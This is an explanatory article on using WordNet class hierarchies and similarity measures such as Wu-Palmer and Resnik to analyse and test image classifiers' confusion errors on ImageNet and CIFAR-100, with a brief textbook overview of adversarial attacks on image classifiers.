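# Using WordNet class hierarchies to explain and test the errors of image classifiers

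## Image classes, WordNet and classification errors

An image classifier is a program that picks the class that best fits a photograph from a fixed list. Many of the most widely used lists come from WordNet, a database of English words that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began in 1985. WordNet groups words into concepts and links each concept to more general and more specific ones. A golden retriever is a kind of dog, a dog is a kind of mammal, and the chain continues up to "entity", which covers everything. When a classifier gets a photograph wrong, researchers can use this hierarchy to measure how far its answer is in meaning from the right one.

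Accuracy, the usual measure, does not account for that distance. It is the share of images for which the classifier's first choice is the true class, so every wrong class counts as equally wrong. Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) objected to this in *Making Better Mistakes* with the example of a self-driving car, for which mistaking a person for a tree is more serious than mistaking a lamppost for one.

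Researchers who apply WordNet to image classifiers mainly ask whether closeness in meaning predicts which errors occur, and whether it can be used to design better tests. The answer to the first question could easily have been no, because WordNet's makers worked from words rather than pictures, and an ordinary classifier learns from pictures without ever seeing a definition.

### How a classifier arrives at a class

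Most modern classifiers are deep neural networks, long chains of simple numerical operations. The numbers that govern these operations, the weights, come from training on images with known classes. Pixels go in at one end. Layer by layer, the network turns them into a shorter list of numbers, the features, which summarise whatever in the image helped to tell the classes apart during training. The final layer then converts the features into one score per class. If $h$ is the vector of features, the score of class $c$ is

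$$s_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c,$$

where $w_c$ is a vector of weights that belongs to class $c$ alone and $b_c$ is a constant. The score is high when the features that are strong in the image are the ones to which $w_c$ gives large weights. Filus and Żarski (2025), in *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, accordingly treat $w_c$ as a class template, the network's stored representation of the class.

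A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

Suppose a network has only three classes, tabby cat, tiger cat and tiger, and gives a photograph the scores 5, 4 and 1. The probabilities are then about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, so the network predicts "tabby cat".

Training adjusts the weights to lower a quantity called the loss. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the true class. It does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. If the photograph shows a tabby, the loss is the same whether the remaining 0.28 goes to "tiger cat" or to "garbage truck". The standard loss therefore contains no information about which classes are related, so a network whose errors follow WordNet must have learned the pattern from the images and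 from how people sorted them.

### The confusion matrix

A confusion matrix shows which errors a classifier makes. It has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, and the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ counts the images of class $i$ that the classifier assigned to class $j$. Correct answers lie on the diagonal. Dividing each row by its total turns the counts into shares.

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) give a real example with the three cats in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*. They ran OpenCLIP, an open model that matches images to the written names of classes, on training photographs from a standard dataset. The model could choose any of the dataset's classes, so a fourth column gives the combined share for all the others. Shares are rounded to the nearest whole per cent.

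| Label in the dataset | Predicted tabby | Predicted tiger cat | Predicted tiger | Predicted another class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby | 76% | 9% | 0% | 15% |
| Tiger cat | 57% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Tiger | 0% | 0% | 99% | 1% |

The model classifies more than half of the "tiger cat" photographs as "tabby" but fewer than a tenth of the tabbies as "tiger cat", so the confusion rate depends on which class is the label. Off-diagonal cells in the matrix can reflect overlapping classes or wrong labels rather than faults of the model. WordNet defines a tiger cat as "a cat having a striped coat" and a tabby as one with a grey or tawny coat "mottled with black", and many household cats fit both definitions. The model classifies 24% of the "tiger cat" photographs as tigers, and Kisel and colleagues take this figure as an estimate of how many actually show tigers.

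### Synsets, hypernyms and common ancestors

The basic unit of WordNet is the synset, a set of synonyms that share one meaning. In *WordNet*, Miller (1995) gives the example of the noun "leaf", which belongs to three synsets: the part of a plant, the sheet of paper, and the hinged flap of a table. About 17% of WordNet's words had more than one meaning at that time. Most synsets also have a short definition.

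WordNet connects synsets with several kinds of link. The most important for classifiers is the link from a concept to its hypernym, a more general concept that includes it. For example, "tree" is a hypernym of "maple", and "plant" is a hypernym of "tree". The reverse link goes to a hyponym, a more specific concept. The relation is transitive, so a maple is also a plant. A noun usually has only one immediate hypernym, so these links form a roughly tree-shaped hierarchy. WordNet also links parts to wholes, such as a brim to a hat, but these links are separate from the hierarchy.

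Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025), in *Semantic Depth Matters*, list some full WordNet paths from the top down. The golden retriever's path has eighteen levels: entity, physical entity, object, whole, living thing, organism, animal, chordate, vertebrate, mammal, placental, carnivore, canine, dog, hunting dog, sporting dog, retriever, golden retriever. The garbage truck's path shares the first four levels, then branches off through "artifact" and "container" towards "motor vehicle" and "truck". The coral reef's path branches off after "object" and ends at level eight.

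The least common subsumer (LCS) of two concepts, sometimes called the lowest common ancestor, is the most specific concept that includes them both. The LCS of the golden retriever and the garbage truck is "whole", at level four, which is too broad to be informative about either. The LCS of the golden retriever and the husky is "dog", at level fourteen. The deeper the LCS, the more two classes have in common, and most WordNet measures of similarity start from some version of this idea. But depth also depends on how finely lexicographers divided each part of the vocabulary, which is why the path to the golden retriever has eighteen levels and the path to a reef has eight. Their choices therefore affect any measure that counts levels.

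### How ImageNet took its classes from WordNet

The link between classifiers and WordNet goes back to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that appeared in 2009. In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues aimed to illustrate most of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun synsets with 500 to 1,000 pictures each. They searched for each synset's synonyms on several image search engines, adding a word from the parent synset to some queries ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translating queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Only about one search result in ten showed the right thing, so they paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the candidates against the synset's definition. Several people voted on each image, and harder synsets needed more votes, so "Burmese cat" needed more than "cat".

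The first release of ImageNet covered 5,247 synsets and 3.2 million images. By August 2014 it had grown to 21,841 synsets and more than 14 million images, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014).

Tying labels to synsets was meant to specify which sense of a word a class stands for, and it often does. "Crane" the bird and "crane" the machine, for example, are separate classes. But images of the wrong sense can still end up in a class. The class "tiger cat" stands for a striped house cat, but WordNet has a second synset with that name for a wild cat of Central and South America, and Kisel and colleagues found photographs of the wild cat in the house cat class. The Mechanical Turk workers saw one definition at a time and answered yes or no, without being asked whether another class would fit better.

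### The datasets

ImageNet-1K is the 1,000-class subset of ImageNet that the organisers of an annual recognition contest selected, and "ImageNet" in a paper on classifiers usually means this subset. It has about 1.28 million training images and one true label per image. Russakovsky and colleagues chose the synsets so that none is an ancestor of another, which is why "golden retriever" is a class and "dog" is not. The selection is uneven. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) counts 118 dog breeds among the classes and only three kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver). Every class has a WordNet identifier, such as n02123045, that identifies its synset.

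Mini-ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet small enough to fit in a computer's memory. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) introduced it, with 600 images from each of 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. It keeps the classes' WordNet identifiers.

CIFAR-100 consists of 60,000 colour images, each 32 × 32 pixels, in 100 classes. In *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, Krizhevsky lists the classes under plain English names in 20 broader groups, and admits that mushrooms do not really belong with "fruit and vegetables". The classes come without WordNet identifiers, so anyone using the WordNet hierarchy must first match each name to a synset.

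iNaturalist takes its photographs and labels from a website where amateur naturalists post sightings and agree on the species. The 2017 edition, by Van Horn, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2017), in *The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection Dataset*, has 5,089 classes. It has a hierarchy too, but one from biological taxonomy, with no WordNet identifiers. That makes it a useful check on whether a finding depends on WordNet in particular.

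### Similar, related, or alike to look at

Much of the difficulty in this field comes from confusing the several everyday meanings of "similar". Two classes are semantically similar when they are close in kind, meaning that they share a specific hypernym, as two breeds of dog do. Relatedness is broader and includes any connection of meaning, including parts, places and uses. A coral reef and the rock beauty, a fish that lives on it, are closely related but hardly similar, since one is a geological formation and the other an animal. Their most specific shared hypernym in WordNet is "object". A car wheel is also related to a sports car, and a space bar to a computer keyboard, because each is part of the other, but a wheel is not a kind of car and a space bar is not a kind of keyboard. All four are ImageNet-1K classes.

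The distinction matters for classifiers because related things appear in the same photographs. A picture of a rock beauty will often include a reef. If the network labels the picture "coral reef", the mistake counts as a severe one under the hierarchy, though a person looking at the picture would immediately see the reason for it.

Visual similarity, or closeness in appearance, is different from similarity in kind. An orchid and a sunflower are both flowers, and CIFAR-100 puts them in the same group, but they are easy to tell apart. Things of different kinds can also look alike. *Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs* (2015) compared classes by a network's outputs and by their distance in WordNet, and found that the football helmet was among the soccer ball's nearest neighbours by network outputs but far from it in WordNet. Often, though, things of the same kind do look alike. Van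 Horn and colleagues use the two-spotted and the seven-spotted ladybug to show how hard it can be to tell species apart.

Visual similarity is also harder to define than semantic similarity. A researcher can compare pixels, the features inside a network, or people's judgements, and the results may not match. *Not just a matter of semantics* (2018) compared five WordNet measures with five visual ones and found that the WordNet measures agreed with each other more than the visual ones did.

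### Adversarial examples

Some classification errors are caused deliberately. An adversarial example is an image with a small alteration, usually too faint for a person to notice, that makes a classifier give a wrong answer, and an attack is a procedure for computing the alteration. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives a particular wrong class chosen beforehand, called the target class. Most attacks use the same mathematics as training, but they change the pixels to raise the loss instead of changing the weights to lower it. The class hierarchy is relevant to both kinds of attack. An untargeted attack counts as a success whether it makes the classifier label a golden retriever as a Labrador or as a garbage truck, although the second error is far worse. A targeted attack on ImageNet-1K has 999 possible targets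 for each image, and the choice of target may determine how hard the test is.

Five attacks recur in this work:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, moving every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, pulls the image back within a fixed limit on the total change.
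- The Carlini-Wagner attack, which bears the names of its two inventors, searches for the smallest change that lifts a wrong class above the right one by a chosen margin.
- DeepFool treats the boundaries between classes as if they were flat, steps towards the nearest one, and repeats this until the prediction changes.
- A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that changes the prediction for most images when an attacker adds it to them.

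## Placing classes in WordNet and measuring their similarity

Measuring how far a wrong class is from the right one in WordNet requires a synset for each. For an ImageNet class, the number in its identifier gives the position of the synset's entry in the WordNet 3.0 files, but the same number may point to a different entry in another version. For CIFAR-100, someone has to match the class names to synsets.

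### Choosing the right sense

WordNet lists the senses of a word in order of frequency in text, and the simplest lookup takes the first noun sense. This is often not the sense shown in the pictures. When Filus and colleagues looked up the CIFAR-100 class "plate", they got home plate, a base in baseball, and had to correct the label by hand. The same lookup returns sealing wax for "seal".

Kim, Kim and Jang (2026), in *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?*, encountered this problem while auditing models that match images with text. Their automatic method took the last word of each CIFAR-100 label, looked up its first three noun senses, and used the closest pair of senses to measure the distance between two classes. The method went wrong for 13 of the 100 labels.

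| CIFAR-100 label | Misleading sense | Sense chosen by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Seal | Sealing wax | Marine mammal |
| Ray | Beam of light | Fish |
| Plate | Baseball base | Dinner dish |
| Skunk | Insult for a person | Animal |
| Turtle | Sweater | Reptile |
| Whale | Fictional giant | Sea mammal |
| Dolphin | Dolphinfish | Toothed whale |
| Sweet pepper | Spice | Bell pepper |
| Maple, oak, palm, pine and willow tree (five labels) | Trees in general | The particular kind of tree |

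The marine mammal is the ninth noun sense of "seal", and the fish is the seventh of "ray", so a search of the first three senses misses both. The five trees failed because each label ends in the word "tree". All five therefore received the same candidates and ended up at distance zero from one another.

Mistakes like these make the models' representations seem to match WordNet less closely than they do. Kim and colleagues measured the correlation between distances in the models' representations of the labels and distances in WordNet, before and after the correction. It rose for all 22 model versions they compared, by between 0.01 and 0.10. They left the other 87 labels with their automatic candidates, though, so some distances may still be based on a word sense that doesn't match the images.

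The rule of taking the closest pair of senses, and the problem with it, are much older than image datasets. Resnik, in *Using Information Content to Evaluate Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy*, found that the rule made "tobacco" more similar to "horse" than to "alcohol", because "horse" is also slang for heroin, and tobacco and heroin both fall under "narcotic". A program that compares words in running text may have no better option, but for image classes somebody can look at the pictures and pick the synset.

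### Irregularities in the hierarchy

Even with the right synset, a class may have more than one position in WordNet. "Dog" has two parents, "canine" and "domestic animal", and every breed inherits both paths to the root. The golden retriever's path through "canine" has eighteen levels, while its path through "domestic animal" has thirteen because it skips every level from "chordate" to "canine". *Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy* (Resnik, 2011) describes multiple parents as very rare in WordNet. That is fair for WordNet as a whole, but in ImageNet-1K they affect more than a tenth of the classes, because that many are dogs.

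When a concept has several parents, researchers can keep every route and use the shortest, or prune the hierarchy until each concept has one parent. Brust and Denzler pruned it for their CIFAR-100 comparison in *Not just a matter of semantics*, removing the links to the parents with the fewest concepts below them.

A class's depth and its similarity to other classes also depend on the version of WordNet. Resnik reproduces an old entry for "pole" in which "artifact" is at the third level, below "object" and "entity". In the paths that Filus and colleagues print, it is at the fifth, because WordNet has since added "physical entity" and "whole" above it. Early versions consisted of several separate hierarchies, so "journey" and "car" had no common ancestor, and Resnik gave the pair a similarity of zero.

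A link in WordNet can also cover either a tiny step in meaning or an enormous one. Resnik's examples are "rabbit ears", which sits directly under "television antenna", and "phytoplankton", directly under "living thing". Jiang and Conrath report in *Semantic Similarity Based on Corpus Statistics and Lexical Taxonomy* that a single parent in the plant section can have several hundred children. They add that WordNet's designers did not build it for computing similarity, and that some of its layers may not suit the purpose. The measures below differ mainly in how they deal with this unevenness.

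### Measures that count links

The simplest measure uses the length of the shortest route between two concepts. If $\text{len}(a,b)$ is the number of links on that route, then

$$\text{path}(a,b) = \frac{1}{1+\text{len}(a,b)}.$$

"Dog" and "cat" are four links apart, through "canine", "carnivore" and "feline", so their path similarity is 1/5. *Sample usage for wordnet* gives the same value. It is part of the documentation for NLTK, the Python language-processing toolkit that Filus and colleagues used. The measure treats all links as equally long, and Resnik objects that it therefore puts a plant and an animal as close together as a white oak and a red oak.

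Leacock-Chodorow similarity (LCH) compares the length of the route with the maximum depth $D$ of the hierarchy:

$$\text{LCH}(a,b) = -\log\frac{\text{len}(a,b)+1}{2D}.$$

This is the form in Debian's *wn.similarity.rst*, the manual of a Python library called Wn. The added one prevents two identical concepts from having infinite similarity. Because of the logarithm, an extra link lowers the score a lot between neighbours and very little between distant concepts. The logarithm does not correct for links that represent unequal differences in meaning. Within one hierarchy, LCH and path similarity rank pairs in the same order because both depend only on path length, but replacing one with the other can change an average or an ordinary correlation.

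Wu-Palmer similarity (WUP) brings in depth. Wu and Palmer, in *Verb Semantics and Lexical Selection*, were trying to translate English verbs into Chinese, where "break" has no general equivalent and the translator must choose among verbs for different kinds of breaking. They needed a way to find the nearest available verb, and wrote

$$\text{WUP}(a,b) = \frac{2N_3}{N_1+N_2+2N_3},$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the distances from the two concepts to their LCS and $N_3$ is the number of levels from the LCS to the root. Since $N_1 + N_3$ is just the depth of the first concept, and likewise for the second, the formula is the same as

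$$\text{WUP}(a,b) = \frac{2\,d(\text{LCS})}{d(a)+d(b)},$$

with $d$ for depth. Two concepts score high if most of the way down from the root is common to both.

WUP therefore treats a link near the bottom of the hierarchy as a smaller difference in meaning than one near the top. Two siblings score 17/18 (0.94) at level 18 and 7/8 (0.88) at level 8, while their path similarity is 1/3 at both levels. This would solve the problem with oaks if depth meant roughly the same thing in every branch of WordNet, but it doesn't.

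### A worked example

The WordNet paths printed by Filus and colleagues are enough to show that the similarity measures give conflicting results. Counting the root as level 1, the golden retriever is at level 18, the garbage truck at level 12 and the coral reef at level 8.

The retriever and the truck meet at "whole", level 4. The route between them has 14 links up and 8 down, 22 in all:

$$\text{WUP} = \frac{2\times 4}{18+12} = \frac{8}{30} \approx 0.27, \qquad \text{path} = \frac{1}{23} \approx 0.043.$$

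The retriever and the reef meet one level higher, at "object", level 3. The route has 15 links up and 5 down:

$$\text{WUP} = \frac{2\times 3}{18+8} = \frac{6}{26} \approx 0.23, \qquad \text{path} = \frac{1}{21} \approx 0.048.$$

The retriever is closer to the truck under WUP but closer to the reef under path similarity. LCH always ranks pairs in the same order as path similarity because, for a fixed maximum depth, it depends only on path length. With a maximum depth of 19, it gives 0.50 for the truck and 0.59 for the reef. The truck scores higher under WUP because it shares one more level of the hierarchy with the retriever. The reef scores higher under path similarity because lexicographers divided reefs less finely than vehicles, so fewer links separate it from the retriever.

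The numbers also depend on details that papers often omit:

| Way of counting | WUP, truck | WUP, reef | Path, truck | Path, reef |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed paths, root at level 1 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.043 | 0.048 |
| Printed paths, root at level 0 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.043 | 0.048 |
| Shortest route, through "domestic animal" | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.056 | 0.063 |
| Printed paths without "physical entity" and "whole" | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.043 | 0.050 |

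Counting levels from 0 follows Resnik, who defines depth as distance from the root. The row for the shortest route follows the Wn library's code in Debian's *similarity.py*, which uses the shortest path from each concept up to the LCS but the longest path from the LCS to the root. A number calculated from a printed path will therefore differ from the software's, though both are correct. When concepts have several parents, the LCS may not lie on the shortest route between the two concepts being compared, according to the documentation of another WordNet library on cljdoc.

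As the last row shows, deleting the two levels that are missing from the old entry for "pole" reverses the order under WUP. Without "whole", the deepest ancestor that either the truck or the reef shares with the retriever is "object", and the reef scores higher because it has fewer levels above it. WUP had ranked the truck higher only because of a single abstract concept near the top of the hierarchy. An extra level at the top would hardly matter for two breeds of dog, which share more than a dozen levels.

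### Measures that use word frequency

Resnik's way around unequal links was to stop counting them. He estimated how often each concept occurs in text and measured how specific it is by its information content,

$$\text{IC}(c) = -\log p(c),$$

where $p(c)$ is the probability that a noun picked from the text names $c$ or anything below it. Each occurrence of "dime" counts towards "dime", "coin", "cash" and so on up to the root. The root has probability 1 and information content 0, and rare, specific concepts have high values. Resnik similarity is the information content of the most informative common ancestor, which is normally the LCS:

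$$\text{Resnik}(a,b) = \text{IC}(\text{LCS}).$$

A long chain of nearly empty levels adds almost nothing to this value, because each level is about as frequent as the next. The measure relies instead on the assumption that a concept's frequency in text reflects how specific it is. In Jiang and Conrath's illustration, a car and a bicycle share "vehicle" and score 8.30, while a car and a fork share only a much broader concept and score 3.53. But a bicycle is as similar to a fork as it is to tableware in general, because both pairs have the same LCS and the measure depends only on the LCS.

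Jiang and Conrath wanted to keep the route and give each link its own length. The length of a link is the information gained by going from parent to child. Everything that belongs to the child also belongs to the parent, so the probability of the child given the parent is $p(\text{child})/p(\text{parent})$, and its negative logarithm is $\text{IC}(\text{child}) - \text{IC}(\text{parent})$. When one adds these lengths along the route, all the concepts in between cancel out, and what remains is

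$$\text{JC distance}(a,b) = \text{IC}(a)+\text{IC}(b)-2\,\text{IC}(\text{LCS}).$$

Their full version can also weight links by depth, density and type, but researchers usually use the short version. It is a distance, so smaller values mean greater similarity.

Lin similarity uses the same three quantities as a ratio:

$$\text{Lin}(a,b) = \frac{2\,\text{IC}(\text{LCS})}{\text{IC}(a)+\text{IC}(b)}.$$

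Lin similarity is WUP with information content in place of depth. Under Lin similarity, every concept has a similarity of 1 to itself, unlike under Resnik similarity. Lin derived the formula from a few general assumptions about similarity, chiefly that it depends on what two things share relative to everything that describes them. Resnik doubts that people judge similarity this way, because identical twins can seem more alike than two identical simple shapes.

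These measures are usually tested on 30 noun pairs that 38 students rated from 0 (unrelated) to 4 (synonyms). Resnik could use 28 of them, since one noun was missing from WordNet. His measure correlated with the average ratings at 0.79 and link counting at 0.66. An individual person's ratings correlated with the average at about 0.90. Lin repeated the test and got 0.79 for Resnik similarity, 0.80 for WUP and 0.83 for his own measure. Jiang and Conrath report 0.83 for theirs. With so few pairs, differences of a few hundredths are too small to show which measure is best.

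A second test by Resnik is more relevant to image classes. He drew 100 pairs at random from frequent nouns, so most pairs were largely unrelated. This time information content scored 0.69, LCH 0.43 and link counting 0.41. LCH scores were too high for many unrelated pairs, because a short route gets the same score near the top of the hierarchy as near the bottom. Most pairs of ImageNet classes are also unrelated, so path similarity and LCH may be unreliable when a study averages over all pairs.

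Word frequencies also cause problems. Ordinary text does not mark senses, so each "crane" counts as both a bird and a machine. Resnik used a text of a million words, in which a class like the rock beauty may not occur. Its probability would then be zero and its information content infinite. Lin smoothed the probabilities to avoid zeros. Brust and Denzler computed information content without text, from a concept's depth and the number of concepts below it. This always gives a value, but the value again depends on how finely the lexicographers divided each branch.

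The measures mostly rank pairs of classes in a similar order (five of them had an average rank correlation of 0.89 on CIFAR-100), but they all use the same hierarchy and so share its mistakes.

### The distribution of values and the problem of ties

A WUP value is hard to interpret without knowing what is typical for the dataset. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, computed it for all pairs of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Half of the pairs score above 0.4, and 95% score below 0.7. The dog breeds form a large block of high values. Brain coral and jackfruit, an animal and a fruit, have a similarity of 0.46, which puts them in the more similar half of all pairs.

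These values are high because nearly everything that can be photographed shares the top levels of the hierarchy. Any two artifacts share at least five levels, so two artifacts at level 10 with nothing more specific in common still score 10/20, or 0.5. A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean "half similar", and a percentile within the dataset is a safer guide than the raw number.

The scale has a different defect at its low end, where distant classes are often tied. The deepest ancestor that the golden retriever shares with any artifact is "whole", so its WUP similarity to artifacts depends only on their depth. Every artifact at level 12, such as the garbage truck, scores 8/30, or 0.27. An artifact at level 8 scores 8/26, or 0.31, and appears closer to the dog only because its branch has fewer levels.

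Path similarity has the same problem. In a hierarchy of this depth, a path from the golden retriever has at most 36 links, so the 999 possible wrong classes share at most 36 values, an average of about 28 classes per value. Resnik similarity gives every artifact the same score against the golden retriever, regardless of the artifact's depth in the hierarchy. In Resnik's test, five pairs of nouns score 2.97 because they have the same shared ancestor. They include "brother" and "monk", which students rated at 2.82, and "lad" and "wizard", which they rated at 0.42. The Jiang-Conrath and Lin measures separate such pairs, but they do so by how specific each concept is, which adds no information about how the two are related.

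Filus and colleagues cite earlier work according to which the depth of the LCS affects similarity only when it is at least five. Both pairs in the worked example have a shallower LCS, so WordNet can't be used to determine whether a golden retriever is closer to a truck or to a reef. We can still infer from it, with some confidence, that both are much further from the retriever than a husky is. The same limit applies to any procedure that selects the class least similar to a given one. If many classes tie for least similar, the program's choice may depend only on their order in the list.

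### Alternatives to WordNet

For plants and animals, a biological taxonomy is usually a better hierarchy than WordNet. Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, compute WUP over ranks such as phylum, class, order, family and genus, so a model that mistakes a warbler for a thrush gets more credit than one that calls it a fungus. Every species is classified by roughly the same ranks, so depth is far more even than in WordNet. Names still have to be matched, since a cougar may appear as *Puma concolor* or *Felis concolor*. Rayeed and colleagues accept either, using a list of synonyms from GBIF, an international biodiversity database. Taxonomies also change between versions. In 2022 GBIF promoted the scaled reptiles from an order to a class, which left them without an order, so the benchmark has to skip that rank for them. These are small problems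 for a dataset like iNaturalist, but a biological taxonomy doesn't cover objects such as garbage trucks.

Human ratings suit a study of whether people would find a mistake reasonable. They can reflect any kind of connection, including ones missing from WordNet's hierarchy. But rating every pair would be hard, since 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs and the classic test had 30. Brust and Denzler also warn that people may not separate meaning from appearance. Someone rating the similarity of an orchid and a sunflower may be picturing them. Such ratings would make a test of whether meaning predicts visual confusion partly circular, because they already include visual similarity.

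Text embeddings scale better. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a word or phrase, and the angle between two embeddings measures their similarity. The similarity values are continuous, so ties are rare, and a phrase doesn't need a dictionary entry. Embeddings also reflect relatedness, which helps explain errors that come from shared scenes but is a drawback when only similarity in kind matters. Resnik noted long ago that similarities learned from text often reflect grammar and style as well as meaning. Word sense is still a problem, because the word "crane" alone doesn't indicate whether the photographs show the bird or the machine, but adding a short definition to the phrase can clarify this.

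Embeddings from a model trained on both pictures and text may already encode which things look alike. A study that tests whether meaning predicts visual errors should therefore use either WordNet or a model trained only on text. When the task is to rank all 999 wrong classes for an image, for instance to choose a target for an attack, embeddings can order the classes that are tied in WordNet.

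## Testing whether closeness in meaning predicts confusions

If closeness in meaning predicts errors, a classifier should most often confuse the pairs of classes that WordNet ranks as most similar. This is easy to check, but the result depends on small choices in the method. Showing that errors stay within broad groups is also much easier than predicting which wrong class the classifier will choose.

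### The procedure

WordNet similarity is the same in both directions and confusion usually isn't, so the first step is to make the confusion matrix symmetric. The usual way is to divide each row by its total and then average the two cells that belong to a pair. Arino and Kikuta (2018), in *ClassSim*, write the result as

$$\text{conf}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{N_{j|i}}{N_i} + \frac{N_{i|j}}{N_j}\right),$$

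where $N_i$ is the number of images of class $i$ and $N_{j|i}$ is the number of those that the classifier assigns to class $j$. They show that for two equally common classes, and an ideal classifier that only has to choose between them, the sum in brackets estimates how far the two classes' images overlap. With 1,000 classes a third class can draw off some of the errors, so the value is only a relative guide. Averaging also discards the direction of the error. In the OpenCLIP example, the 57% for tiger cats classified as tabbies and the 9% for the reverse both become 33%.

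The second step is to drop the diagonal, because its cells agree with WordNet no matter how the hierarchy arranges the other classes. Every class is perfectly similar to itself, and a decent classifier labels most images of each class correctly.

What remains for 100 classes is a list of 4,950 pairs. Each pair gets a rank $r$ by WordNet similarity and a rank $q$ by confusion, with tied pairs sharing their average rank. Spearman's rank correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks:

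$$\rho = \frac{\sum (r-\bar r)(q-\bar q)}{\sqrt{\sum (r-\bar r)^2 \, \sum (q-\bar q)^2}}.$$

The rank correlation is 1 if the two orders agree completely, near 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other. Ranks suit WordNet similarity because its values have an order but no natural unit.

The last step is to find out what correlation chance would produce. Standard significance tests assume independent observations, but each of the 100 classes appears in 99 pairs, so one class with odd photographs affects all 99. A Mantel test accounts for this by shuffling the class names. The researcher randomly reassigns the names in the WordNet matrix, leaves the confusion matrix unchanged, recalculates the correlation, and repeats this thousands of times. Each shuffle preserves the structure within both matrices but breaks the match between them. If hardly any shuffles produce a correlation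 as high as the original, chance is a poor explanation for it.

### A toy case

Imagine a classifier with two dogs and two trucks, and 100 test images of each:

| True class | Predicted retriever | Predicted husky | Predicted garbage truck | Predicted fire engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden retriever | 76 | 18 | 3 | 3 |
| Husky | 14 | 77 | 5 | 4 |
| Garbage truck | 4 | 3 | 77 | 16 |
| Fire engine | 3 | 5 | 12 | 80 |

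Of the classifier's 90 errors, 60 confuse the two dog classes with each other or the two truck classes with each other. Only one of the three possible wrong answers for each class is of the same kind, so we would expect 30 such errors if they were spread evenly. In the symmetric confusion matrix, the dog pair has a confusion of 16%, the truck pair 14%, and the four mixed pairs between 3% and 4.5%. If we assign a similarity of 1 to the dog and truck pairs and 0 to the mixed pairs, the rank correlation between similarity and confusion is 0.83.

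The shuffling test can't confirm this result, although it looks strong. Four names have 24 possible orders, but four classes can be divided into two pairs in only three ways. The real pairing gives 0.83 and the other two give −0.21 and −0.62. Each pairing turns up in a third of all shuffles, so a third of the shuffles match the real result. No confusion matrix of this size could do better, and more photographs wouldn't help, because the limit comes from the number of classes. Six classes in three pairs allow 15 pairings and eight classes in four pairs allow 105, so eight is the smallest number of paired classes for which a perfect match would turn up in fewer than one shuffle in twenty.

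The 60 errors show that this classifier's mistakes aren't uniform, but they don't establish that WordNet is the right explanation for the pattern, because almost any sensible grouping of four classes would match WordNet's.

### Blocks in large confusion matrices

The first large test was *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?* (Deng, Berg and colleagues, 2010), which used nine million ImageNet photographs from 10,184 classes, half for training and half for testing. The best classifier counted small, hand-designed visual patterns in different parts of the image and passed the counts to one yes-or-no classifier per class. None of the classifiers tested were deep networks. The best one was right 34% of the time with 200 random classes and 6.4% of the time with all 10,184.

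The confusion matrix covered the 7,404 classes at the ends of WordNet's branches, ordered by going through the hierarchy branch by branch. The errors clustered in blocks along the diagonal. The two largest blocks roughly matched "animal" and "artifact", and both contained smaller blocks at finer levels of the hierarchy. Nearly all other classes, such as "dishrag", were easy to distinguish from a German shepherd, and only a few related ones, such as the husky, were difficult.

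Outside the blocks there was a lot of noise and a fainter plaid pattern of stripes. Deng and colleagues interpret the plaid as a sign that WordNet's order doesn't fully agree with visual confusion. The sorting may contribute, because it puts all the classes in a single line, where two branches that look alike can end up far apart. A classifier that predicts one class too often also produces a vertical stripe at that class, whatever the class means. Filus and Żarski saw such stripes in deep networks early in training, when the networks assigned images of all kinds to a few classes.

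Deng and colleagues then asked whether WordNet predicts how hard a whole set of classes is to classify. They defined the distance $h(i,j)$ between two classes as the height of their lowest common ancestor, meaning the length of the longest path from that ancestor down to the end of a branch. For example, a sailboat is at distance 6 from any aircraft. The smaller the average distance over all pairs in a set, the denser the set. They compared 134 fungi, 183 hoofed animals, 262 vehicles, 200 classes from an older benchmark and three random sets of 200.

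Accuracy was lower on denser sets, and the order of difficulty was the same for all four classification methods. Accuracy was more than three times as high on the random sets as on the fungi, even though the fungi had fewer classes, which should have made them easier. This is good evidence that density matters, but it comes from only seven sets, and fungi differ from random objects in more than their place in WordNet. The measure is also affected by oddities in WordNet, such as tuna appearing once as a fish and once as a food, in distant branches.

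Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, found the same structure in deep networks. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image to detect local patterns, then combines them into more complex ones layer by layer. In several public convolutional networks, more than 98% of errors on ImageNet-1K fell within two blocks of the confusion matrix, one for natural things such as plants and animals and the other for artifacts. If the errors had been spread uniformly, only about half would have fallen within these blocks. Alsallakh and colleagues first reordered the matrix by similarity, which tends to create blocks by itself, but sorting by WordNet gave the same grouping.

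The blocks also form early in training. When Alsallakh and colleagues trained AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, the main blocks were visible after one pass through the training images. Subgroups emerged during the second pass, and by the end of training the network mostly confused classes within narrow groups. Simple classifiers that used only the features from early layers could separate the broad groups almost as well as the full network, but telling similar classes apart required the deeper layers.

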